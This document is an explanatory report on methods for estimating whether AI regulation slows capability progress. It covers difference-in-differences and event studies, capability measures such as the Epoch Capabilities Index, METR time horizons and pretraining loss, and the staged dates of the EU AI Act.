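# Methods for Estimating How Much Regulation Slows AI Capability Progress

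## What has to be compared with what

Governments in Europe, North America and Asia now regulate artificial intelligence, and people often dispute whether a new rule slows the growth of AI capabilities (what AI systems can do) and by how much. Most of the methods for estimating this effect come from economics, where researchers have long asked similar questions about minimum wages and health insurance.

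After a law takes effect, researchers can record which models companies build under it, but not which models the same companies would have built in the same years without it. That unobserved alternative is the counterfactual. Economists call its absence the fundamental problem of causal inference, a phrase that *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) takes from the statistician Paul Holland. Any figure for a rule's effect is therefore the observed outcome minus an estimate of the counterfactual, and most disagreements are about that estimate.

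Three sets of rules serve as the main test cases:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's privacy law, and it restricts how companies collect and use personal data, including data for training models.
- The EU AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models beneath them.
- US chip export controls restrict the sale abroad, above all to China, of the advanced chips that developers use to train and run large models.

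### Three questions that debate runs together

"Does regulation slow AI?" can be a question about at least three outcomes. Access delay is the time between a model's release in one country and its release in another. Local activity is the amount of investment and the number of models, patents and researchers in one jurisdiction. Frontier pace is how fast the world's most capable models improve, including unreleased models.

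News coverage easily confuses one of these with another. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by four American companies and found that 11% reached the EU later than the US or never. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reported this as rules "stalling AI adoption". Release dates do not measure adoption, which is how many people and firms use AI, and they do not show whether the companies built their models any later.

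A hypothetical example shows the difference between access and pace. A Californian lab finishes a new model every 180 days, and each scores 10 points higher than the last on some capability scale. The lab releases each model in the US 30 days after finishing it. A European rule then requires paperwork that takes a separate legal team another 100 days.

| Model | Score | Finished | US release | EU release without the rule | EU release with the rule |
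|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | day 0 | day 30 | day 30 | day 130 |
| B | 110 | day 180 | day 210 | day 210 | day 310 |
| C | 120 | day 360 | day 390 | day 390 | day 490 |

The access delay is 100 days for every model. Frontier pace is 10 points per 180 days with or without the rule, because the rule does not change the dates in the "finished" column. Suppose the paperwork also takes engineers away from the next model, so that each model takes 190 days. Frontier pace then falls by about 5%, but the access delay is still 100 days. Someone who knew only the release dates in the two markets could not infer the slowdown from the length of the delay.

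Conversely, a worldwide cap on the computing power used in training would slow the frontier and could leave every country with the same release date. Proposals of roughly this kind are under discussion. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training). Labs would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit applies to the models a lab trains, wherever it sells them.

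People can also lose access to a model without any change in AI capability. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for everyone. The models still existed, so the capability frontier was unchanged.

Local activity can also change independently of progress at the frontier. If a Paris start-up moves to San Francisco and continues the same work, France loses a lab and the US gains one, but the frontier advances as before.

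### Finding a stand-in for the missing world

Researchers usually estimate what would have happened without a rule by using a comparison group of countries, firms or models that the rule does not cover. In a well-known example, *Minimum Wages and Employment* (Card and Krueger, 1994) surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants on both sides of the border between New Jersey and Pennsylvania, before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour on 1 April 1992. It then compared employment growth in New Jersey with growth in Pennsylvania, where the minimum wage did not change.

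Economists call the method difference-in-differences. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, describe it as arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design, meaning one for cases where the researcher could not assign the rule at random. It takes the change in the regulated group and subtracts the change in the comparison group over the same period:

effect = (regulated after − regulated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

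Four invented numbers can illustrate it. They are the numbers of AI models that developers in two countries release per year, before and after one country adopts a rule.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the rule | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Comparison country | 40 | 52 | +12 |

Difference-in-differences estimates the rule's effect as 6 − 12 = −6 models. It assumes that without the rule, the regulated country would have added 12 models to its original 20, as the comparison country did, and produced 32 instead of 26. A before-and-after comparison of the regulated country alone would make the rule seem harmless or even helpful, because output rose by 6. A comparison of the two countries in the later year alone would show the regulated country 26 models behind, and a critic might blame the rule for the whole gap, although 20 models of it existed before the rule.

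That answer assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the rule, both countries would have changed by the same amount. The two countries can differ in size, wealth or talent, because the subtraction removes any constant difference. But the assumption fails if something unrelated to the rule makes them grow differently. For example, if only the comparison country had an investment boom in the same years, the boom's whole effect would be wrongly counted as an effect of the rule.

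No data can prove parallel trends, because the assumption is about what would have happened in the regulated country without the rule, which nobody observed. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) calls it untestable for this reason. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. This helps, but Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often have low power, so they can easily miss a real divergence. They describe an alternative, which is to assume that the groups diverged after the rule by no more than they ever did before it. If the yearly changes in the two invented countries had previously differed by up to 4 models, the estimate of −6 becomes a range from −10 to −2, before accounting for random noise.

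The estimate also depends on the choice of scale, which is a serious problem for AI. In the table, the regulated country grew by 30% (from 20 to 26), and so did the comparison country (from 40 to 52). Assuming equal percentage growth instead of equal growth in numbers therefore gives a counterfactual of 26 and an effect of zero from the same data. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) makes the same point about wages, where parallel trends in wages do not imply parallel trends in their logarithm. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) adds that trends that are parallel on one scale are typically not parallel on another, which makes it hard for the assumption to be uncontroversial. Many AI quantities, including training compute, have grown multiplicatively, so a percentage scale is usually easier to defend for them. A researcher should still choose the scale,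 and explain the choice, before seeing the result it gives.

The rule must also not change behaviour before it applies (anticipation) or affect the comparison group (spillover). Spillover is harder to rule out when labs sell worldwide. If no single country is a good match, researchers can use a weighted combination of several, called a synthetic control.

Even when all of this holds, the method estimates the rule's effect only on the places or firms it covered, not what the same rule would do elsewhere. The method also suits some of the three questions better than others. For access delay, the US release date is a natural comparison. For local activity, other countries can serve as the comparison if used with care. Frontier pace has no obvious comparison group, because there is only one world frontier and no way to observe the same labs without the rule. Estimates of frontier pace therefore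 have to rely on extrapolated trends and on evidence from inside the labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing some such evidence, including how a lab allocates its computing power and how much of its research AI itself performs.

### How a rule could slow capabilities, or fail to

An estimate is easier to believe when there is a plausible route from the rule to the result.

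The route that critics mention most is compliance work, which diverts money and staff from research to documentation and legal review. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) cites a study of 61 countries in which firms heavily exposed to EU markets lost on average 8% of profits and 2% of sales after the GDPR took effect. Small technology firms lost more, while large IT service providers showed no significant decline. Lower profits do not necessarily mean slower capability progress, and the companies at the AI frontier are large. If the pattern carries over to AI, the effects of compliance work should appear in local activity, among start-ups, well before they appear in the pace of frontier progress.

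Testing before release delays a model that is already finished. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that a mandatory security assessment in China delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by roughly six months, though most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the documentation had become standard. Such delays may soon matter in the US too, where Dario Amodei has called for mandatory tests for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). A test of this kind certainly delays users' access, but it slows frontier progress only if it ties up people and chips that the next model needs, or if the lab depends on income from one model to pay for the next.

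Limits on data or chips can reduce capability most directly because they affect training itself. A developer that cannot lawfully use certain personal data, or cannot buy enough advanced chips, may train a weaker model or train it later. How much weaker the model is depends on the available substitutes.

Uncertainty can slow work even when the eventual rule is mild. Building a data centre is hard to undo, so a company that does not know what the law will require has reason to wait. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen consider this the most consistent finding in the literature. In their clearest example, from medical devices, the first firm in a new product category spends about a third longer in the US approval process than the firms that follow it, and the delay shrinks when regulators publish objective guidance.

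The same example shows how a rule could speed up capability progress. If unclear liability deters investment, investment may rise once a law makes liability clear. Some rules will also have no measurable effect on capabilities, for instance where they require tests that a lab already runs.

Redirected research is harder to classify. The GDPR increased demand for privacy-enhancing technology, and some firms moved from radical new products towards incremental ones. Abiri argues that chip scarcity pushed Chinese developers such as DeepSeek towards methods that need far less computing power, and cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. This evidence is suggestive at best, because research spending is an input, patents are only a partial measure of output, and the study covers chip companies rather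 than AI labs. A Chinese lab that became more efficient under the controls should be compared with the same lab using the same methods and more chips, which might have got further.

### The two claims under test

One side of the public debate argues that regulation holds AI back. US Vice President JD Vance told a 2025 summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), a paper for the Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, Joshua Levine argues that the main loss from a rule is the products and discoveries that never appear, which compliance spending does not measure. Few on this side reject every rule. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, asks for light-touch legislation that meets core concerns "without sacrificing AI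 innovation".

Levine's counterfactual argument about unseen losses is sound but limited, and the evidence offered for it is weaker. The Cato Institute paper reports that 36 of the world's 50 largest technology firms by market value are American and 3 are European, and that venture capital investment in US start-ups in 2023 was 165% greater than in the EU. It names European regulation as a key cause. Like the 26 missing models in the table, these gaps are measured at a single point in time, so they do not show how much of the gap existed before the rules.

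The opposing claim is that the trade-off between regulation and innovation is largely false. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, attributes the technology gap between Europe and the US to deeper features of the American legal and economic system rather than to strict European law. The causes Bradford cites include Europe's fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) contrasts this work with Vance's statement to the EU that it was "late to the race" in AI because of its digital rules. Abiri goes further and argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation, citing a British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision. Participants' funding rose by 15%.

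Bradford's list is a good reason not to attribute the whole gap between Europe and the US to regulation, but it does not show that regulation has no effect. Shallow capital markets could explain most of the gap while the GDPR added a little. Bradford accepts that digital regulation can impose real compliance costs, especially on smaller firms. Abiri's more optimistic cases come largely from finance, cars and environmental law, and it is an open question how far they apply to training large models.

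The two sides also often argue about different things. Levine worries most that rules will hinder the spread of AI through the economy, while Bradford is explaining where technology companies develop. Regulation could delay a European release and cause a shortage of European start-ups without slowing improvement in the world's best models.

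## Measuring capability progress

Researchers first need a measure of each model's capability to find out whether a rule slowed progress in the world's best models. The main candidates are an index that combines many tests, the length of the tasks a model can complete, and how accurately it predicts text. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measures input rather than capability.

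A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks, stops measuring progress once models approach the highest score they can achieve on it. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes how this happened to MMLU, a general-knowledge test. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, but since 2024 every leading model has scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much higher by answering correctly. MMLU scores plotted over time would show progress stopping in 2024, the year the EU AI Act entered into force, and a reader might mistake the test's limit for an effect of the Act.

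### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI gets round this problem with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model. Many models have been tested on several of the benchmarks, so Epoch can tell which benchmarks are harder, just as a school can compare two exams if enough pupils sit both. A model gets a higher score by doing well on the harder ones.

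The calculation uses item response theory, which specialists in educational testing developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, which is its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units, and α is its slope, also called discrimination. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

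| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A steep benchmark separates models well only over a narrow range. By the formula, a model at 164 should score 98.0% on ARC-AGI and a model at 166 should score 98.7%, a difference that could easily be lost in ordinary noise. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks. Epoch AI scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results lie between 10% and 90%.

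Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the organisation moved the index to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026. The Bayesian model estimates capability, difficulty and slope together, and gives a range of plausible values for each. The published score is the average of the range, and a 90% interval shows how uncertain it is. The estimates use only benchmark results, so an AI model's release date or computing power cannot influence its score. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Because all the scores are estimated together, new benchmark results can also change the scores of old models. Someone studying a rule should therefore take all scores from the same version of the index.

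A single number also hides differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. A rule that slowed only one kind of work, such as research on dangerous biology, might barely change the general index.

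### Time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. It pays programmers to complete a range of tasks, from questions that take seconds to projects that take many hours, and records how long they need. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve for how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Unlike the ECI, which derives its scale of difficulty from the models' own results, this method bases the scale on how long people take.

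Lee lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The last figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To estimate where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and the longest tasks in its suite at the time took people only about 30 hours. Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing one task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

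Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off for it. The difficulty remains. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

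METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Much human work depends on other people or has goals that change along the way, and a model's time horizon on such work could be quite different.

### Pretraining loss

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code, and the training process rewards good results. Pretraining loss describes only the model produced by the first stage.

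Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The researcher shows the model some text it has not trained on, looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

loss = −average of ln(probability of the correct token)

If a model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 1.04. A lower loss is better. Some sources call this quantity log-perplexity.

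Labs used to keep their loss figures secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, compared with 45% at a loss of 0.8. Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December.

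Loss has advantages for a study of regulation. Today's models are not close to a ceiling on it, the test data can stay the same for years, and Kaplan notes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes OpenAI's data as covering 13 models on a fixed set of the company's own code. It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

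But loss can stay flat while capabilities improve, as one stretch of that record shows. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in between came from later training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Someone who saw only the loss curve could have concluded that OpenAI made no progress from 2023 to late 2025, and could have looked for a regulation to explain it.

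OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published curve may not correct for this. The set of test code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this unlikely but possible. Each lab tests on its own code, so losses from different labs are not comparable. Only the slopes of the curves can be compared, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article.

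### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, describes that version as combining internal and external benchmarks on one scale. The figures below come from oaoage's AI-written summary.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
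| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The index score rose 10 points across the three Sonnet models with almost no change in loss. o1 scored 15.5 index points higher than GPT-4o, also with no change in loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the same index scores for GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3, and notes that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

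Seven models are a small sample, and Anthropic built the index itself. But the reasoning models' scores do not seem to depend on Anthropic's private tests. In Epoch AI's public data, o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1, close to Anthropic's 142.5 and 149.

Loss can therefore overstate or understate how much a regulation slows capability progress. A rule that made pretraining harder might push labs to spend more on reinforcement learning, and the loss curve would then exaggerate the slowdown. A rule that restricted reinforcement learning could slow capability progress without changing loss. Kaplan also warns, as 凤凰网 reports, that a lab could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A legal limit on loss would give labs a reason to do this, which they mostly lacked while loss was a private research tool.

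### Scales without a natural unit

A more basic objection to all three measures is that equal steps on their scales may not represent equal gains in capability. For example, no one has shown that a rise from 130 to 140 on the ECI is the same gain as a rise from 150 to 160, or even what "the same gain" would mean.

The amount of progress shown by time horizons depends on the unit used. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier with about 6 hours. In hours, that gain equals all earlier progress in AI. It is also just one doubling, whereas the rise from GPT-3.5's 30 seconds to 6 hours took nine and a half. METR's well-known chart uses doublings, which is sensible, but both descriptions fit the data.

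The choice is less visible in the ECI, which assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. A different curve might fit about as well but change the spacing between ECI scores. If the gap from 140 to 150 shrank to 8 points and the gap from 150 to 160 grew to 12, steady progress would look like acceleration even though no benchmark result had changed. Loss is defined exactly, but a drop of 0.01 may not bring the same gain in useful abilities at a loss of 0.9 as at 0.7.

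A trend can be straight on one scale and bent on another, which weakens any statement that progress has sped up or slowed down by some percentage. A statistical test for a change in trend does not remove this problem. Epoch AI found that the frontier improved by about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, and that growth in METR's time horizon also sped up by 40% in October 2024. The agreement between the two measures is somewhat reassuring, but both depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI cautions that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

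Changing the scale does not change the order of the models or their dates. If a Chinese model in October matches the level that the best American model reached in March, the observed lag is seven months on any scale that ranks the models in the same way. This is a good reason to express the effect of a rule in months. But an estimate of when a model would have arrived without the rule still depends on the scale, because the researcher has to extend a trend that will be straight only on the scale they picked.

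### Turning a gap into months

Suppose that a study finds the frontier 3 ECI points below where it would have been without some rule. To convert the gap into time, divide it by the slope of the trend:

delay in months = 12 × gap ÷ yearly progress

At 15 points a year, 3 points equals 2.4 months of progress. At two and a half times that rate, 37.5 points a year, it equals about one month, and at the 8 points a year that Epoch AI found before April 2024, it equals 4.5 months. On the other two measures, a given difference also equals fewer months when progress is faster. The time-horizon slopes below come from *METR Time Horizons*, which contrasts METR's older estimate of one doubling every 7 months with about 3.5 months for recent models. The loss slopes are Cotra and Denain's for the periods before and after February 2026.

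| Gap | Slower trend | Delay | Faster trend | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ECI points | 15 points a year | 2.4 months | 37.5 points a year | 1.0 month |
| Time horizon half as long | doubles every 7 months | 7 months | doubles every 3.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Loss higher by 0.01 | falls 0.022 a year | 5.5 months | falls 0.156 a year | 0.8 months |

A slowdown measured in months therefore depends on both the rule's effect and how fast the author thinks AI would otherwise have moved. Two people can agree on the 3 points and still disagree by a factor of four about the delay. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Epoch AI gives a slope of 14 points a year for the frontier since the first reasoning models in September 2024, but only 6 for models without reasoning. At the slower rate, the 3 points would equal a delay of six months.

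A delay in months can also be converted into index points. A mandatory two-month pause before each training run leaves the index 2.5 points lower when progress is 15 points a year, and 6.25 points lower when it is 37.5. The same delay would therefore look harsher on the index in a year of fast progress. A study should report the gap in points, the slope and the delay in months, so that readers can redo the division with a slope they find more plausible.

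The slope should also be the one that would have held without the rule. If a rule cuts progress from 15 points a year to 12, the gap after one year is 3 points. Dividing the gap by the unregulated slope of 15 gives a delay so far of 2.4 months, which is how long ago the unregulated frontier would have passed the present level. Dividing by the regulated slope of 12 instead gives 3 months, which is how much longer the regulated frontier needs to reach the level it would otherwise have had today. Because the slope has changed, the gap keeps growing and reaches 6 points after two years, whereas after a one-off interruption it would have stayed at 3.

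Expressing uncertainty intervals in months also shows how precise the measures are. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1's ECI score is 140.9 to 143.7, a width of 2.8 points, or about 2.2 months at 15 points a year. The time-horizon interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, a width of 3.7 doublings, or 13 months on the faster trend and 26 on the slower one. A study comparing individual models by time horizon could not detect a delay of a few months in that range. The ECI is more precise, if one accepts its curve. Using many models reduces the noise in either measure but does not correct an error in the scale.

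### Released and internal models

Most measurements cover only released models, but the frontier also includes unreleased ones, and the difference can be large. Anthropic's December 2026 charts include three internal models from August, September and November of that year. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese AI publication 机器之心. OpenAI's loss chart also includes an unreleased model, which Cotra and Denain left out when fitting their trend.

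A rule on release can set back the released frontier without slowing the internal one. Suppose labs improve their best internal model by 15 points a year and release each model one month after finishing it. A new law then requires three more months of testing before release, and the testing takes no staff or chips from research. The internal frontier still advances by 15 points a year, but the released frontier falls 3.75 points behind where it would have been and remains that far behind.

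A trend fitted to the released models would at first look worse than that. In the first year under the law, the public would receive only nine months' worth of progress, or 11.25 points, and an analyst with only that year's data might report that AI development had slowed by a quarter. In the second year, the released frontier would again rise by 15 points, because the law would have delayed releases once without changing the pace of development.

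Analysts can also underestimate a rule's effect. A rule that stopped all frontier training tomorrow might leave the released frontier rising for months, while labs tested and released models they had already finished. An analyst who looked only at public models would find no effect just when the effect on the internal frontier was greatest.

Outsiders know only what labs disclose about their most capable internal models. The compute allocation reports that Anthropic has proposed would show how much effort goes into new models, but not how capable those models are. Published loss curves are useful despite their faults, because a lab can measure a model's loss long before anyone decides whether to release it. For estimating the effect of a rule on release, the most informative data would be the dates when the lab finished each model and released it to the public, along with a capability score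 from the day it was finished.

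## Defining the rule and dating its effect

A before-and-after comparison needs a rule and a start date. Neither is obvious for the EU AI Act, which contains several sets of duties for different companies and has plausible start dates from 2021 to 2028. These choices can change the sign of an estimate as well as its size.

### The dates of the EU AI Act

The earliest candidate is 21 April 2021, the date of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021). The proposal took more than three years to become law. European Sources Online dates the informal agreement between the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, to 9 December 2023. The later dates in the table come from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and, for older models, its *Guidelines for providers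 of general-purpose AI models*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council agree on a text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
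| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk systems apply (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply (originally 2 August 2027) |

General-purpose models, such as GPT-5, can do many kinds of task. High-risk systems help make sensitive decisions. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) gives the examples of analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications.

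On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the dates for high-risk systems, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amending law came out on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, six days before the main high-risk duties would have applied. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

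The right date depends on the outcome being studied and the companies a duty covers. For frontier models, the most relevant dates are August 2025 and August 2026. The main duties for software that screens job applicants have not started, so a study planned in 2025 to measure their effect from August 2026 would now start too early. Developers had no new duties in August 2024, the date people most often give for the Act. Some studies start much earlier, including a patent study, discussed later, that counts from 2021.

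### Early responses and late evidence

Companies can respond to a rule as soon as they expect it, and they had longer to anticipate some parts of the Act than others. The 2021 proposal dealt with specific uses of AI, so makers of CV-screening software had reason to pay attention from the start. Developers of general-purpose models had more reason to respond to the December 2023 agreement, about 20 months before their duties applied.

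Expectations can also be wrong. Lewis Silkin (2025), a law firm, reported that in July 2025 a Commission spokesperson rejected calls for a delay, saying "There is no stop the clock." In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. A company that believed the July statement would have prepared for the August 2026 deadline, while a more sceptical competitor might have waited. After the proposal, both had reason to slow down, although the old deadline was still the law.

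Labs can also bring activity forward when they anticipate a rule. A general-purpose model released on 1 August 2025 has two years to comply, while one released two days later must comply immediately. If a lab therefore moves one release from August to July, July's count rises by one and August's falls by one. Comparing the two months then shows a drop of two, although the total is unchanged. Leaving out the months on either side of the deadline removes most of this distortion.

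When a rule starts to apply, labs usually finish the models already in training under their old plans. The resulting lag depends on the lab's schedule, which outsiders rarely know. The hypothetical Californian lab from earlier finishes a model every 180 days and releases it 30 days later. If a rule starts to apply just after the lab has started a model, the next one starts on day 180, finishes on day 360 and reaches the public on day 390. The first release planned entirely under the rule therefore comes almost 13 months after the rule started to apply.

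Regulators need time too. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect one year before the power to enforce them. Even now, the Commission prefers to start with an informal discussion with the developer, according to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (European Commission, 2026). If that fails, the Commission can demand access to a model, fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or restrict the model's sale. By early December 2026, it had held these powers for only four months.

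Other parts of the AI Act's rollout were late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the code of practice for general-purpose models was due on 2 May 2025. It came out on 10 July, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties applied. Member states had to name their national authorities by 2 August 2025, but about a year later only a few had notified the Commission of a final choice.

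The last delay is the wait for data. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, and companies report research spending once a year or once a quarter. Evidence from inside labs can take much longer. For example, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, in November 2026.

These delays add up: if, in August 2026, enforcement began to change what labs chose to train, the first affected models might appear in late 2027 and patents on the underlying work in 2028. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen warn that the effects of regulation can take years to appear. Effects can also shrink over time, as the GDPR's effect on investment seems to have done, so a single estimate should state how long after the rule it applies.

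### The event-study regression

An event study estimates a separate effect for each period before and after a rule, instead of one average. *Two-stage differences in differences* gives a common form of the regression, which for countries and years becomes:

Y(i,t) = λ(i) + γ(t) + Σ β(r) × D(r,i,t) + ε(i,t)

Y is the outcome in country i and year t, such as the number of models released. λ is a constant for each country, which accounts for lasting differences in size or wealth. γ is a constant for each year, which accounts for changes common to all countries. D equals 1 if country i ever adopts the rule and year t is r years after the start date, and 0 otherwise. Negative values of r are years before the start date. ε is whatever the other terms do not explain.

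The researcher has to leave out one year as the base, and *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) describes leaving out the last year before the rule, r = −1, as the most common practice. With one regulated and one comparison country, each coefficient is then easy to calculate by hand:

β(r) = gap between the countries in year r − gap between them in the base year

Economists call the coefficients for years before the rule "leads" and those from its start onwards "lags". The lags show how the effect develops over time. The leads are a form of placebo test, as *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) explains, because a rule nobody expected cannot have had an effect before it began. If trends were parallel, the leads should be close to zero.

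The table below applies this to invented figures for models released per year. A government proposes a law at the start of year 4 and applies it from the start of year 7.

| Year | Comparison country | Regulated country | Gap | β if the law starts in year 7 | β if the law starts in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| 2 | 32 | 22 | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| 3 | 34 | 24 | −10 | +10 | 0 (base) |
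| 4 | 36 | 22 | −14 | +6 | −4 |
| 5 | 38 | 20 | −18 | +2 | −8 |
| 6 | 40 | 20 | −20 | 0 (base) | −10 |
| 7 | 42 | 26 | −16 | +4 | −6 |
| 8 | 44 | 28 | −16 | +4 | −6 |

A researcher who dates the law from year 7 finds that it added 4 models a year. Another, whose arithmetic is also correct, dates it from year 4 and finds that, once it applied, it reduced output by 6 models a year.

If companies held back because they expected the law, the second answer is right. By year 6 anticipation had already cost the country 10 models a year, and that depressed year became the base for the first answer. When the law's details became clear, some companies resumed work, and the recovery looked like a benefit of the law. In general, with parallel trends:

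estimate = true effect − effect of anticipation in the base year

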